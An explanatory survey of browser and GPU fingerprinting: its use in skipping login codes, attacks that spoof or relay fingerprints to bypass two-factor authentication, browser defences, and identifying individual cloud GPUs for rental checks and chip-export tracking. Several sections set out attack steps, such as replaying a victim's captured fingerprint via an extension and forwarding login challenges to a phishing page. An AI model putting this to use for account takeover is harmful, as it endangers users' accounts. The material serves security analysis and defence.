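Two-factor authentication requires something besides a password, usually a code from the user's phone. Many people find this annoying, so some sites skip the code when the browser's fingerprint matches an earlier login. *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (Lin, Ilia and colleagues, 2022) tested 300 popular sites and found that 16 used fingerprints to remember a device, while the rest relied on cookies. The 16 included two of the four banks in the sample and four of the eight tax-preparation sites.

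The attack starts with a phishing page, a fake login page that captures the victim's password. The page also runs the real site's fingerprinting code in the victim's browser and saves the results. The attacker then logs in from another computer, where a browser extension sends the real site the saved values, including the victim's renderer string and canvas images.

Fourteen of the 16 sites normally required a second factor for logins from an unknown device, and the attack bypassed it on nine of them. The other five accepted only internet addresses the victim had used before. Three of the nine also checked the address, but they read it from a line in the request where the attacker could enter the victim's address.

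*Rods with Laser Beams* (Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues, 2023) found that 18.7 percent of 1.7 million phishing pages fingerprinted their visitors. Among pages that had attracted real users, the share was 24 percent. Some pages do this to hide from security companies' crawlers, but the data can also be sold. A user's fingerprint data can sell for up to $200, compared with an average of about $15 for stolen logins.

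### Comparing a trace with the claimed GPU

The timing check is for logins in which the password and all the ordinary attributes look right. The site has the browser produce a new DrawnApart trace and then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the renderer string that the browser reports. If the string is not in its database, it requires a code.
2. A neural network converts the trace into an embedding.
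3. The site calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and the average embedding of known devices with the same renderer string.
4. If the similarity reaches a chosen threshold, the site skips the code. Otherwise, it requires one.

This check identifies only the type of GPU, because the site compares the visitor's trace with that of a typical device of the claimed type, not with the visitor's earlier traces.

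Laor and colleagues tested the check on the field-study data from February and March 2021. For an honest visit, they compared the trace with the average for its true renderer string. For a spoofing attempt, they compared it with the averages for other strings. They also tried three ways of labelling the traces when training the network:

| Training label | Number of labels | Honest visits that skip the code when 99% of spoofing is caught | When 99.9% is caught |
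|---|---|---|---|
| individual device | 714 | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| renderer string | 226 | 19.4% | 9.0% |
| GPU model | 168 | 11.1% | 2.4% |

Renderer strings worked best as training labels. Labeling by GPU model merged strings that list the same GPU but different software, which probably trained the network to ignore differences that the check depends on.

Even the best version does nothing for most honest users. Suppose a site receives 10,000 honest logins and 100 logins with perfectly copied fingerprints:

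| Rule for skipping the code | Honest logins that skip it | Copied logins that skip it |
|---|---|---|
| whenever the ordinary fingerprint matches | 10,000 | 100 |
| similarity of at least 0.752 | 1,940 | 1 |
| similarity of at least 0.857 | 900 | 0.1 on average |
| never | 0 | 0 |

A site that always requires a code could skip it for about one honest login in five, but a site that now trusts any familiar fingerprint would have to start requiring a code for four honest logins in five. The timings do carry information, since skipping the code for a random 1 percent of logins would also stop 99 percent of the attacks but would help only 1 percent of honest users.

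Honest users' scores overlap with those of spoofing attempts, so a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all the attacks also excludes most honest visits. Measurement noise lowers some honest scores, as do differences between individual cards, which move a card's trace away from the average for its type. A user whose device has unusual timings might therefore have to enter a code at every login, while another user with the same type of device almost never does. The published percentages count visits, so they don't show how evenly the benefit is spread.

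They also leave out visitors whose renderer strings were missing or were not in the training data. These visitors would always need a code.

### An attacker with the same GPU

Laor and colleagues write that even attackers with identical hardware can't reliably escape detection. They point out that most devices in their data shared a renderer string with another device but still had distinguishable embeddings.

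That suggests timings can sometimes separate two devices of the same type, but the login check doesn't use them this way. If the attacker's computer has the same renderer string as the victim's, the site compares both with the same average. The attacker's trace is then just like an honest visit in the test, so it should pass about as often, 19.4 percent of the time at the lower threshold and 9.0 percent at the higher one. The check would still stop most of these attacks, but only because it requires a code from most people, and it would do no better than choosing at random which logins need one.

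The 99 and 99.9 percent figures do not cover this case, because every spoofing attempt in the test paired a trace with an average from a different renderer string. Some of those strings probably named the same GPU model with different software, but the results don't show these separately.

An attacker may not find it difficult to get a matching computer. The phishing page gives the attacker the victim's renderer string, and 21 percent of devices in the field study shared the most common one. To detect such an attacker, the site would have to compare the trace with the victim's own earlier traces. Researchers could test how well this works on the existing data by storing one device's traces for each renderer string and measuring how often other devices with that string pass as that device.

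### How many challenges an attacker would have to record

A phishing page can record a timing trace too, typically in 1.6 seconds. To make recorded traces useless, Laor and colleagues propose a challenge-and-response scheme in which the site changes the stall function at every login by combining several mathematical operations. If there are *M* operations to choose from and a function contains up to *L* of them in sequence, the number of possible challenges is

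*C* = *M* + *M*² + … + *M*^*L*.

With ten operations and a maximum length of five, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 possible sequences. Recording them all at one per second would take about 31 hours, and nobody is likely to keep a phishing page open that long. Raising the maximum length to six would extend the time to almost 13 days.

The experiments did not test this defence. They all used one fixed challenge, with the hyperbolic sine as the stall function, and Laor and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could record and replay a trace. The reported detection rates therefore apply to attackers who copy the victim's ordinary attributes but submit a trace from a different type of GPU.

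The formula may also overstate the attacker's work. It counts a multiplication followed by a sine and the reverse as two challenges. If the order hardly affects the timings, only 3,002 combinations remain, which would take 50 minutes to record. If the time for a combination is roughly the sum of the times for its parts, an attacker might need only ten recordings, one for each operation, to predict the rest. Attackers can model an arbiter PUF similarly. Contention between execution units could make the timings harder to predict, but nobody has measured by how much.

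### Where the correct answers come from

For each new challenge, the site also has to collect reference traces from honest devices, because it can't calculate what trace a given type of GPU should produce. Covering every combination of 226 renderer strings and 111,110 challenges would take about 25 million average embeddings. Even one trace for each would take 465 days to collect at 1.6 seconds per trace, though many users' devices could share the work. The site could start with a smaller set, but it would have to add challenges faster than attackers could record them. It might also have to retrain the network, which has only learned from traces made with the hyperbolic sine.

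*Picasso* (Bursztein, Malyshev and colleagues, 2016) describes a method developed at Google for a similar problem. The server sends the browser a random number, called a seed, which determines the text, circles and curves that the browser draws in sequence on a hidden canvas. After each step, the browser combines the picture with the previous result to produce a short code, so a single different pixel changes the final code. That code identifies the type of browser, operating system and graphics hardware, but not the individual device.

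Picasso collects its reference answers from users' browsers. The server sends each browser one challenge whose answer it knows and others whose answers it doesn't. If the browser gets the known one right, the server records its other answers, and it accepts a new answer as correct once enough browsers agree on it. This requires a service to have more users than an attacker has devices, which is realistic for Google but not for a small website.

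In February 2015, Bursztein and colleagues tested Picasso on 52 million clients. It distinguished all the main combinations of browser and operating system with 100 percent accuracy, though they counted only answers given by at least 10,000 clients with the same browser description. It often failed to distinguish neighbouring versions, such as Windows 8 and 8.1. The test also exposed two password-guessing campaigns, in which attackers ran automated browsers on Linux servers and disguised them as various ordinary browsers.

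One challenge produced about 130,000 different answers, which take up 520 kilobytes. At that rate, 111,110 challenges would need 58 gigabytes, so collecting the answers would be harder than storing them. The live trial used a single fixed seed, so it did not test this, although an earlier trial with about 272,000 clients used up to a thousand seeds.

Laor and colleagues object that an attacker could answer every Picasso challenge correctly by owning a device for each common operating system and installing all the common browsers. An attacker who owned a computer with each common type of GPU could defeat their own check in the same way.

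### Letting each device supply its own answers

*Morellian Analysis for Browsers* (Laperdrix, Avoine and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that compares a device's pictures with its own earlier ones, so the site doesn't need reference answers from other people's devices. At each login, the site repeats a drawing challenge from the previous login and checks that the new picture matches the old one exactly. It also sends a new challenge and saves that picture for the next login. At the first login there is no earlier picture to compare, so the user has to prove their identity in another way.

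The drawings contain random text with varying sizes, rotations, colours and shadows. A conservative estimate gives about 2¹⁵⁴ possible challenges, far too many to record. Answering a challenge takes less than a quarter of a second.

Because the output is deterministic, an honest browser passes every time until an update or some other change alters how it draws. Laperdrix and colleagues followed 158 devices for more than a year, repeating one drawing every four hours, and on half of the devices the result changed three times or fewer. Honest users would therefore need far fewer codes than with the timing check.

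Computers with the same configuration often draw the same picture. When Laperdrix and colleagues sent one challenge to over 1.1 million devices, 9.9 percent drew the most common picture. They also grouped the devices by browser fingerprint, and in 57.9 percent of the desktop groups every device drew the same picture. An attacker who sets up a computer with the victim's browser fingerprint therefore has a good chance of passing the check.

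Timings could help here because they can differ between identically configured machines. A site could use the same two-challenge system with DrawnApart traces, comparing each device's new trace with its previous one for the same challenge. The site would need no reference data from other devices, and it would be checking for the individual card instead of its type. Neither team tested this combination. Laor and colleagues suggest using timings only when the picture has changed, to judge whether an update or an attacker caused the change.

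### Passing the challenge to the real device

An attacker can defeat any of these methods without recording or predicting anything. The attacker starts a login at the real site and forwards the site's challenge to a phishing page open in the victim's browser. The victim's device produces the correct answer, and the attacker sends it back to the real site. Adding more possible challenges doesn't help, because the attacker needs the answer to only one.

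Laperdrix and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop this, but argue that it makes attacks harder because the victim has to be on the phishing page during the login, so a list of stolen passwords is no longer enough. But *Dual Study of Canvas Fingerprinting based Authentication* (Liu and Saxena, 2024) describes an attack in which the victim can answer later. The attacker saves the challenge, breaks off the login and lures the victim to a page that draws the picture. The site repeats the challenge at the next login attempt because it hasn't received an answer.

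A time limit would prevent such long delays but would do little to stop immediate forwarding. A DrawnApart trace takes more than a second to collect, and the time varies between devices, so an extra tenth of a second would be hard to notice. Checking internet addresses is more useful, because the attacker still connects to the real site from a different place. Address checks protected the five sites that resisted the attack by Lin and colleagues, but they also require honest users to enter extra codes when they log in from somewhere new.

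## What browsers can do against GPU timing

Login checks need reliable GPU timings, but trackers can use them too. According to Laor and colleagues, DrawnApart works only if the page can start drawing operations in parallel, the GPU assigns them to execution units predictably, and the page can measure how long they take. A race between threads needs the first two conditions but records an order instead of a time. A browser can interfere with any of these conditions or stop the script from running.

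### Less parallel work

A browser could in principle confine each page to one execution unit. The page could then no longer compare units, and a trace would reveal little more than the speed of that one unit, which could still help identify the type of GPU. However, a page on a GPU with 24 units could lose up to 23/24 of its computing power, a severe loss because WebGL relies on parallel work. Current graphics interfaces also have no way to restrict a page to some of the units.

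Alternatively, the browser could draw everything on the CPU. This would stop pages from timing the GPU, although they could still time the CPU. Maps, games and other demanding pages would become much slower.

### Random assignment

Laor and colleagues think that assigning work to the GPU's units at random is the defence that would affect users least. All the units would stay busy, so most drawings should take about as long as before. But browser makers can't introduce this defence alone, because hardware inside the GPU normally assigns the work.

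Shuffling hides which unit produced which time but doesn't change the times, so sorted traces can still differ between cards. For example, a card with one unusually slow unit will still occasionally produce an unusually slow drawing. Shuffling also doesn't change the card's overall speed.

How much a page can still learn depends on how often the GPU shuffles the order in which it assigns work to its units. If it chose one random order per visit, the page could still discover which of its points slow each other down, and so recover the contention pattern without knowing which units were involved. If it chose a new order for every drawing, the page could learn only how often such delays occur. Laor and colleagues expect random assignment to have some effect but give no measurements.

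### Noise in the clock

Chrome adds up to 100 microseconds of random noise to the clock that web pages read. Laor and colleagues ran their main experiments with this noise in place. They then simulated stronger noise by adding random amounts to the offscreen traces from their 23 identical Gen 4 PCs. The base rate for these PCs is 4.3 percent. The first two columns below give their results, and the other two are estimates of how long a tracker would need to cancel the extra noise, starting from 1.6 seconds per trace.

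| Maximum noise | Accuracy | Time needed if the tracker averages traces | Time needed if it uses longer drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 63.5% | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 300 microseconds | 37.6% | 14 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1,100 microseconds | 31.3% | 3.2 minutes | 18 seconds |

The tracker has to average nine traces to cancel noise three times as strong. Longer drawings should work faster if the differences between units grow in proportion to the workload. The simulation didn't include either response, so a tracker with more time could probably do better than 31.3 percent.

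Tripling the noise reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, but increasing it to 1,100 microseconds reduced accuracy by only six more, possibly because each trace contains 1,024 measurements. Random noise of up to 1,100 microseconds has a standard deviation of about 318 microseconds, but averaging the whole trace cuts the error to about 10. The classifier may therefore still recognise some PCs by their overall speed after the noise has hidden the finer pattern. Noise in the page's clock also does not affect the GPU's own timer.

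The Tor Project, which develops a browser for anonymous use, went much further. An older design document for Tor Browser describes rounding clocks to 100 milliseconds. Suppose two GPUs differ by 0.05 milliseconds on a drawing that takes 5 milliseconds. A page would have to repeat the drawing about 2,000 times, which takes ten seconds, before the difference added up to one clock step. Tor's developers thought advertisers would have little interest in attacks that take several seconds. They also acknowledged that rounding is not enough, because a page can estimate time by running a predictable calculation in a loop.

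Santos-Grueiro got mixed results from rounding in small tests of whether a page can detect other activity on the GPU. One score fell from 0.637 to 0.500, no better than guessing, with rounding to 32 milliseconds, but another rose slightly, from 0.588 to 0.644, with rounding to 8 milliseconds.

A browser could alter the result of a race, even though a race has no clock readings to disturb. Santos-Grueiro built a browser extension that changes a few bytes of the data a page reads back from WebGPU. This might disturb a race trace, but it would leave most of the trace intact, and classifiers already work despite some noise. The changes can also make legitimate calculations wrong.

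### Why uniform pictures don't help

Many existing defences aim to make every computer draw the same picture or to hide the pixels from the page. Wu and colleagues, for example, remove differences in floating-point arithmetic so that a WebGL scene looks identical on different machines. Laor and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop DrawnApart, which measures how long the drawing takes and doesn't use the picture itself. Uniform arithmetic also doesn't determine the outcome of a race.

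Tor Browser also prevents pages from reading a canvas, as Firefox can in some configurations. This could disable the offscreen timer, which relies on requesting the finished picture, if the browser refused the request without waiting for the GPU to finish drawing. The onscreen timer doesn't make that request and would still work.

### Blocking the script

A fingerprinting script can't measure anything if the browser blocks it. Brave and extensions such as Ghostery and Privacy Badger use lists of known trackers to block such scripts. According to Mozilla's *Privacy Capabilities Overview*, Firefox also blocks domains on a list of known fingerprinters in both its Standard and Strict modes. In private windows, however, it doesn't block listed domains that also carry an anti-fraud label.

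Such lists are incomplete, so Laor and colleagues suggest that browsers also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a long series of timed drawings that shows the user almost nothing. JavaScript engines already monitor running code to make it faster, and a browser could use the same monitoring to detect this pattern, then add noise or block the script. Legitimate graphics benchmarks may behave similarly, and nobody has tested how often this defence would interrupt them. The defence would probably also miss a race like the one in LockedApart, which on PCs needs only one batch of work and no clock readings.

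### Restricting WebGL, and Tor Browser's experience

Turning off WebGL would stop DrawnApart completely. Laor and colleagues cite work by Snyder and colleagues, who found that less than 1 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites needed it. But the sites that use it include Google Maps, Microsoft Office Online, Amazon and IKEA.

In an older design document, the Tor Project recognised that WebGL allows "performance fingerprinting". As a compromise, its browser ran WebGL content only after the user clicked on it, and a minimal mode hid details of the graphics driver. The browser also disabled WebGL 2 and all optional WebGL extensions. Laor and colleagues write that the minimal mode blocks ANGLE_instanced_arrays, an extension that DrawnApart uses.

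That protection may no longer exist. Tor Project's *Bug 27290* explains that developers dropped the setting behind the minimal mode in 2018 because it could make WebGL fail and it overrode Resist Fingerprinting, a broader set of Firefox protections. A new version of Firefox then removed the separate setting that disabled WebGL extensions, which made them available again, according to Tor Project's *WebGL extensions are not disabled anymore with Tor Browser*. Developers may have restored the block since, but even then an attacker might be able to rewrite DrawnApart to work without the extension.

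Requiring a click also caused problems. Finkel (2020), in the Tor Project discussion *RFC*, asked whether Tor Browser should restrict WebGL for privacy and named Google Maps as a site that would work less well. A reply described a login page where nothing happened and there was nothing to click. A developer had earlier given a similar reason for leaving WebGL on by default, saying that websites broke "in weird ways" without it (gk, in *Use sane about:config value*).

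It is unclear how Tor Browser now handles GPU timing. The Tor Project's *How Tor Browser protects you against browser fingerprinting* covers canvas blocking and the script blocker NoScript, but not GPU timing. *The Design and Implementation of Tor Browser* (Perry, Clark and colleagues, 2024) requires that no third party can link a user's activity on different sites through fingerprinting, but the draft's implementation section is still unwritten. Neither source makes clear whether Tor Browser supports WebGPU.

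### The 2026 study of WebGPU

Santos-Grueiro's June 2026 study included the crawl of popular websites, the volunteers' benchmark, and laboratory tests on a Windows computer and an Apple M1. The benchmark yielded 1,095 records after duplicates were removed. The laboratory tests measured what a page could detect about known activity on the GPU. Small trials measured how well several defences worked and what drawbacks they had.

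Of the 56 sites on which the crawler found WebGPU, 32 only checked which GPU was available. One also requested access to it, and 23 only referred to WebGPU in their scripts. On 28 of the sites, the WebGPU code appeared near code associated with fingerprinting. That doesn't prove that the sites used WebGPU to identify visitors, because one script can combine fingerprinting with unrelated functions.

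The volunteers' records show how much the measurements varied between browsers:

| Information used | Distinct groups among 1,095 records | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU features and limits that the browser reports | 122 | 5.19 bits |
| results of test calculations and drawings | 16 | 3.25 bits |
| test results and timings | 1,095 | 10.10 bits |

Every record was unique when timings were included. To be a useful fingerprint, the timings must also recur when the same browser returns, since even a random number would be unique on each visit.

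Santos-Grueiro reports that the active WebGPU signature stayed the same for 57 of the 80 browsers that ran the benchmark more than once. This can't be the signature that made all 1,095 records unique, because if 57 browsers repeated their signatures exactly, the 1,127 completed runs could contain at most 1,070 different ones. The repeat check probably left out the timings, so it doesn't show whether timings can identify a returning browser.

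The clearest leak in the laboratory involved browsing history rather than hardware identity. Browsers save compiled GPU programs to avoid recompiling them. The time a program took to prepare often showed a page whether the browser had compiled it before, sometimes even in another browser profile. Browsers could address this by keeping separate saved programs for each site. An approximation of that defence on the M1 lowered the detection score from 0.759 to 0.520, close to guessing, and added about half a millisecond to preparation. This defence wouldn't prevent a page from comparing execution units.

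### What current browsers reveal

In the WebGPU tests, Chrome revealed the GPU's maker and architecture, such as AMD and RDNA 3. Safari revealed that it was using Apple's graphics system. Santos-Grueiro's tools could not record a maker or model from Firefox.

Brave recently began restricting this information by default. From version 1.93, it gives all users the same WebGL vendor and renderer strings and leaves the WebGPU description of the GPU empty (Sahib, *Brave improves protections against GPU fingerprinting*). It also randomises the list of WebGL extensions for each site and session.

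These changes hide the reported GPU type but don't alter the timings. They still make tracking harder, because a tracker can no longer use the renderer string to narrow its search before comparing traces. They also break the login check that Laor and colleagues proposed, so Brave users would probably have to enter a code every time they log in.

Mozilla's source code shows that Firefox has optional protections for WebGL details, WebGPU limits and clock precision. According to Mozilla's *Fingerprinting*, none of them was among the fingerprinting protections enabled for Firefox 150 in April 2026, although Firefox separately adds some noise to its clocks. The enabled protections include adding noise to canvas images in private windows and Strict mode. At various times, that noise has removed road labels from Google Maps, broken SoundCloud's waveforms and prevented some users from joining Google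 Meet. The full Resist Fingerprinting mode is off by default, and Mozilla doesn't support it.

*[WPE][GTK] Investigate AdvancedPrivacyProtections* (Catanzaro, 2024) reports that Safari's private browsing mode has protections for canvas, WebGL and audio. The description doesn't explain what changes for WebGL or whether the protections affect timing.

### Do trackers use execution-unit timing?

None of these studies or browser documents shows a real tracker timing individual execution units. Sahib reports that most websites in a small crawl by Brave used WebGL and WebGPU only for fingerprinting. However, Sahib gives no figures and describes only the collection of GPU details. Santos-Grueiro found no site that submitted WebGPU work while loading.

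This is weak evidence that trackers don't use the method. Santos-Grueiro's crawler looked for work submitted through WebGPU, while DrawnApart uses WebGL. The crawler also didn't respond to consent dialogs, so it would have missed trackers that start only after a visitor consents. A better test would record WebGL activity on popular sites, including their login pages, and look for long series of nearly identical drawings, each followed by a clock reading.

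## Telling identical data-centre GPUs apart

Someone who rents a GPU in the cloud faces none of these browser restrictions. The customer can run almost any program on the card and read the chip's cycle counter, but can't see the card itself. The provider supplies a model name, and the driver reports a UUID, a long number that identifies the individual card. The UUID is enough if the provider is honest, but a dishonest provider that controls the driver can fake it, so the customer needs evidence from the card's behaviour.

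Tee and Happel used a race between SMs to measure how well software can tell Nvidia H200 cards apart. They want to use such fingerprints to monitor where AI chips are, but their experiment did not test that use.

### A race that changes with a seed

Their program refines AtomicIncrement, the counter race that Hohentanner and colleagues ran in browsers. After a warm-up, it runs on all the card's SMs at once and repeats these steps for many rounds:

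1. A seed starts a pseudorandom generator, which selects one thread on each SM.
2. The generator also sets a delay for that thread.
3. After the delay, the thread adds 1 to a counter shared by the whole GPU and records the value it found there.
4. At regular intervals, all the SMs wait for one another before they continue.

The fingerprint is the list of recorded values from all the SMs. Only one thread per SM races at a time, so threads on the same SM don't compete with one another.

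The threads and delays look random, but a given seed produces the same ones on every run, so two runs with the same seed set up the same races. A different seed delays different SMs, changing which ones reach the counter at nearly the same time. Small differences between cards are most likely to change the order in which these SMs arrive. Tee and Happel developed the program by repeated testing, without a detailed understanding of the chip's internals, and they don't report how much each step contributes.

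The seed also makes the fingerprint a challenge-response test, with a new seed for each check. The verifier has to know the correct responses in advance, so it needs a *registration* phase in which it runs the program on the card with every seed it plans to use.

### Comparing two fingerprints

To allow for noise, Tee and Happel measure the distance between two lists. They take the difference at each position, ignore its sign and add up the results, a sum known as the L1 distance:

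*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*xₙ* − *yₙ*|.

In this invented example, registered cards A and B each have three SMs that race for two rounds. Each cell contains the values from both rounds.

| Fingerprint | SM 1 | SM 2 | SM 3 | Distance from the new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new run | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | – |
| card A | 0, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 2 |
| card B | 2, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 8 |

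The new run differs from card A's fingerprint only because SMs 2 and 3 swapped places in the first round. It is much closer to A than to B, so the verifier attributes it to A.

### The test on 24 cards

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through Vast.ai, a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each card with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each card and seed, they treated eight runs as registered fingerprints and the other two as new ones to identify. They compared each new fingerprint with 192 registered ones, eight of which came from the same card. They repeated this with different splits of the ten runs and combined the results.

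The closest registered fingerprint came from the right card 98.8 percent of the time, against a base rate of 4.2 percent. The method needed no trained classifier. Some runs differed greatly from others on the same card, so Tee and Happel also tried taking two new runs and keeping the one with the closer match, which raised the accuracy to 100 percent.

They don't report how many servers held the 24 cards. H200s usually come in servers of eight. If these cards came from three such servers, a fingerprint that reflected only the server would have identified the right card about one time in eight. If the cards were spread over 24 servers, differences between the servers could have contributed more to the result. But the race takes place inside the GPU, so the server can affect it less than it can affect the timing of a drawing through a browser.

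Tee and Happel's 95 percent confidence intervals, 97.3 to 99.5 percent for single runs and 98.5 to 100 percent for pairs, are too narrow. They match the standard calculation for 480 and 240 independent trials, but runs on the same card aren't independent. If a 25th card had an unusually noisy fingerprint, or one very similar to another card's, many of its runs would probably fail together.

A more cautious calculation counts each card once, which gives 24 successes in 24 trials. The lower limit is then the accuracy *q* at which 24 successes in a row would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

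*q*²⁴ = 0.025, so *q* ≈ 0.86.

Even an accuracy of 86 percent would be about 20 times the base rate, so the experiment is good evidence that these H200s differed measurably. It is weaker evidence that the method almost never fails.

### Rejecting a card that nobody registered

The right card was always among the 24 candidates. But a customer who has registered card A needs to know whether a new answer came from A or from some other H200, perhaps one that nobody has registered.

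Suppose an unregistered card C in the invented example returns 0 and 3 from SM 1, 2 and 4 from SM 2, and 1 and 5 from SM 3. Its distance is 2 from card A and 6 from card B, so choosing the closest match would mistakenly identify C as A. Setting a maximum distance wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the genuine new run from A was also at a distance of 2.

A yes-or-no check needs a maximum distance for accepting a card, along with the rates at which it rejects the right card and accepts a different one. Tee and Happel show that distances between cards are generally larger than distances between runs on one card, but they don't choose a maximum or report a false-acceptance rate. Keeping the better of two runs could increase false acceptances, because a different card would get two chances to pass.

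Twenty-four cards form 276 pairs, so even if a check separated every pair, the true false-acceptance rate could still be about 1 percent. That estimate treats the pairs as independent, although each card belongs to 23 of them. At a rate of 1 percent, about 100 cards in a fleet of 10,000 could pass as card A. Researchers could get a first estimate of the rate from the existing data by leaving one card at a time out of the registered set and counting how often it passes as a registered card. Tee and Happel expect that larger groups of cards would need more fingerprints at registration and at each later check.

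### How long the fingerprint lasts

Besides transport, Tee and Happel list ageing, power cycles and temperature as conditions that need testing. They don't report how much time passed between the ten runs on each card. If all ten were in one session, they may have shared temporary features that a restart would remove, as seems to have happened with DrawnApart.

Load, another possible problem, had little effect in one test. Alpay and Başaran, who had distinguished two L40s by their cache latencies, kept one of them fully loaded for an hour and measured it every minute. The average latency from each SM drifted by at most 0.08 cycles, and the overall pattern matched one measured on the idle card.

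The finer details did change under load. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to identify which of the card's 142 SMs a program was running on. When trained on idle measurements, it was right 99.2 percent of the time on the idle card but only 8.5 percent of the time under load. Training on measurements from the loaded card raised the accuracy under load to 91.4 percent. Identifying an SM is a different task from recognising a card, so this doesn't show that a busy L40 would be mistaken for another. But it is a good reason to register a card under the conditions in which the verifier will later check it.

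*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a similar latency test for customers who don't trust their provider. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the measurements typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. The test distinguished two Nvidia Blackwell cards with 100 percent accuracy, but they were different products, so the result is evidence only that the test can identify a GPU's type.

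Doku, Szefer and Smith (2026), in *Hardware Fingerprinting FTQC via Quantum Decoder Timing*, studied another kind of cloud hardware over a much longer period. They tried to tell apart three IBM quantum processors of the same design. Quantum processors make frequent errors, and a program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, works out how to correct them. The decoder takes longer when there are more errors, and each processor has its own pattern of errors. A classifier identified the processor from these decoding times with up to 89 percent accuracy, against a base rate of 33 percent, over 14 runs across 68 days, during which IBM recalibrated the processors daily.

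This doesn't show how long a GPU fingerprint lasts, because the mechanism is too different. Doku and colleagues also timed the decoder on their own workstation, which an outsider couldn't access. But a similar schedule would suit the H200s. Researchers could rent the same cards again after several weeks and check the matches against the UUIDs, as long as the provider had no reason to falsify them.

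### Could someone predict the answers?

A fingerprint is useful against a dishonest provider only if the provider can't calculate it without the card. Nobody has shown that this is true for the H200 program.

In a further test on eight cards with 16 seeds, Tee and Happel found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, so an old recording made with another seed won't pass. The new answer may still be predictable, because anyone with the code can work out the threads and delays from the seed, and much of the difference between seeds may therefore be the same on every card.

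If each SM always reached the counter after its known delay plus a fixed time of its own, an attacker would need only 132 numbers, one for each SM, to predict the order for any seed. The attacker could estimate these numbers from recorded fingerprints, much as with an arbiter PUF. Contention and noise complicate a real race but don't necessarily make it secure.

Tee and Happel have published their code and data, so other researchers could try this attack by fitting a model of each card to 15 of the 16 seeds and predicting the card's response to the last. If the prediction was about as close to the real response as another run on the same card, the method would be insecure against anyone with that much data. If the prediction failed, the method might still be insecure against a provider that has the card in its own building and can record responses to thousands of seeds.

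Tee and Happel acknowledge that an attacker might simulate the card, and say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of attacks and improvements. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones could still face a new one. However, the verifier would have to run the secret programs on each card at registration to have answers to compare with later ones.

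### False claims in rental markets

Some rental markets pay strangers to supply hardware, which gives suppliers a reason to exaggerate what they have. In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, a network that rewards people for supplying computing power. Its chief executive, Shadid, said that users had faked the devices to collect rewards, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The incident doesn't show that any customer rented a fake GPU.

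Markets of this kind mainly test how much work a device can do. On io.net, suppliers' devices have to solve a cryptographic puzzle every hour. The solution takes a lot of computation to find but is easy to check, as io.net explains in *Proof of Work*. On a newer page with the same title, io.net tells suppliers to expect up to 15 minutes of load per hour.

Another marketplace, Chutes, tries to stop suppliers from claiming a more powerful GPU than they have. It has each supplier's GPU carry out a series of matrix multiplications, each building on the last, and uses the time taken to estimate the GPU's speed and memory. It checks diagonal slices of the results, which saves sending whole matrices. Chutes also combines the GPU's UUID with a random challenge to create an encryption key, but it hasn't published the code for this, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard it would be to fake a UUID.

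Speed alone can wrongly suggest that a rented GPU is not the model the seller claims. *PRISM* (2025) reports measurements of more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production clusters, where the time for matrix multiplication varied between cards by 1.64 to 14.04 percent. A card that runs 10 percent slower than expected may therefore still be the advertised model.

A card's internal structure is better evidence of its type than its speed on one task. In the tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the V100's memory behaved as a single region, the H200's cache had two parts, and the B200's SMs fell into two groups of 74. A cheaper card might match the claimed speed on one task, but it would be unlikely to show the same structure too.

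### Recognising a card from an earlier rental

Identifying individual GPUs would let a customer tell whether a rented card is one they had used before. During the first rental, the customer could register 20 seeds with eight runs each, which would take just under eight minutes at the speed of the H200 program. Each later rental would use up one seed. A reliable match could warn the customer about a card that had given faulty results before. The customer could also check whether a provider had replaced a card reserved for long-term use.

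A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because a restart, a new driver or a different load might also have changed the fingerprint. A match couldn't prove that the card was a genuine H200, because a card that was already mislabelled when the customer registered it would still match.

Attackers may also want to recognise cloud hardware. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) covers attacks that require sharing a server with the victim in serverless clouds, where the provider chooses a machine each time a customer's program runs. The attacker fingerprints the server used for each run and gives each new server a number. The attacker can then tell from the sequence of numbers when the program has run on the same server again.

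Even an unpredictable fingerprint wouldn't prove which card did the customer's work. A provider could recognise the fingerprinting program, forward it to the registered H200 and run everything else on a cheaper GPU. This would be harder if the test ran during the job at times the provider couldn't predict, or if the test and the job were combined so closely that the provider couldn't separate them. Nobody has tested either approach with the H200 program.

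Some newer cards offer *attestation*, a statement of the device's identity or state signed with a cryptographic key held on the chip. According to io.net's *Confidential compute attestation overview*, customers who rent its confidential-computing machines can use attestation to check that their H200s are genuine Nvidia hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* rates these signed statements as stronger evidence than latency measurements and recommends its own timing method for cards that can't produce them.

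## Using fingerprints to check where an AI chip is

Export officials want to know which country an AI chip is in because the US government has limited sales of top-end AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. The government wants to protect the American lead in AI and keep the chips away from the Chinese military.

Smugglers have got around these restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, because any estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

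A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) recounts that he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling does happen.

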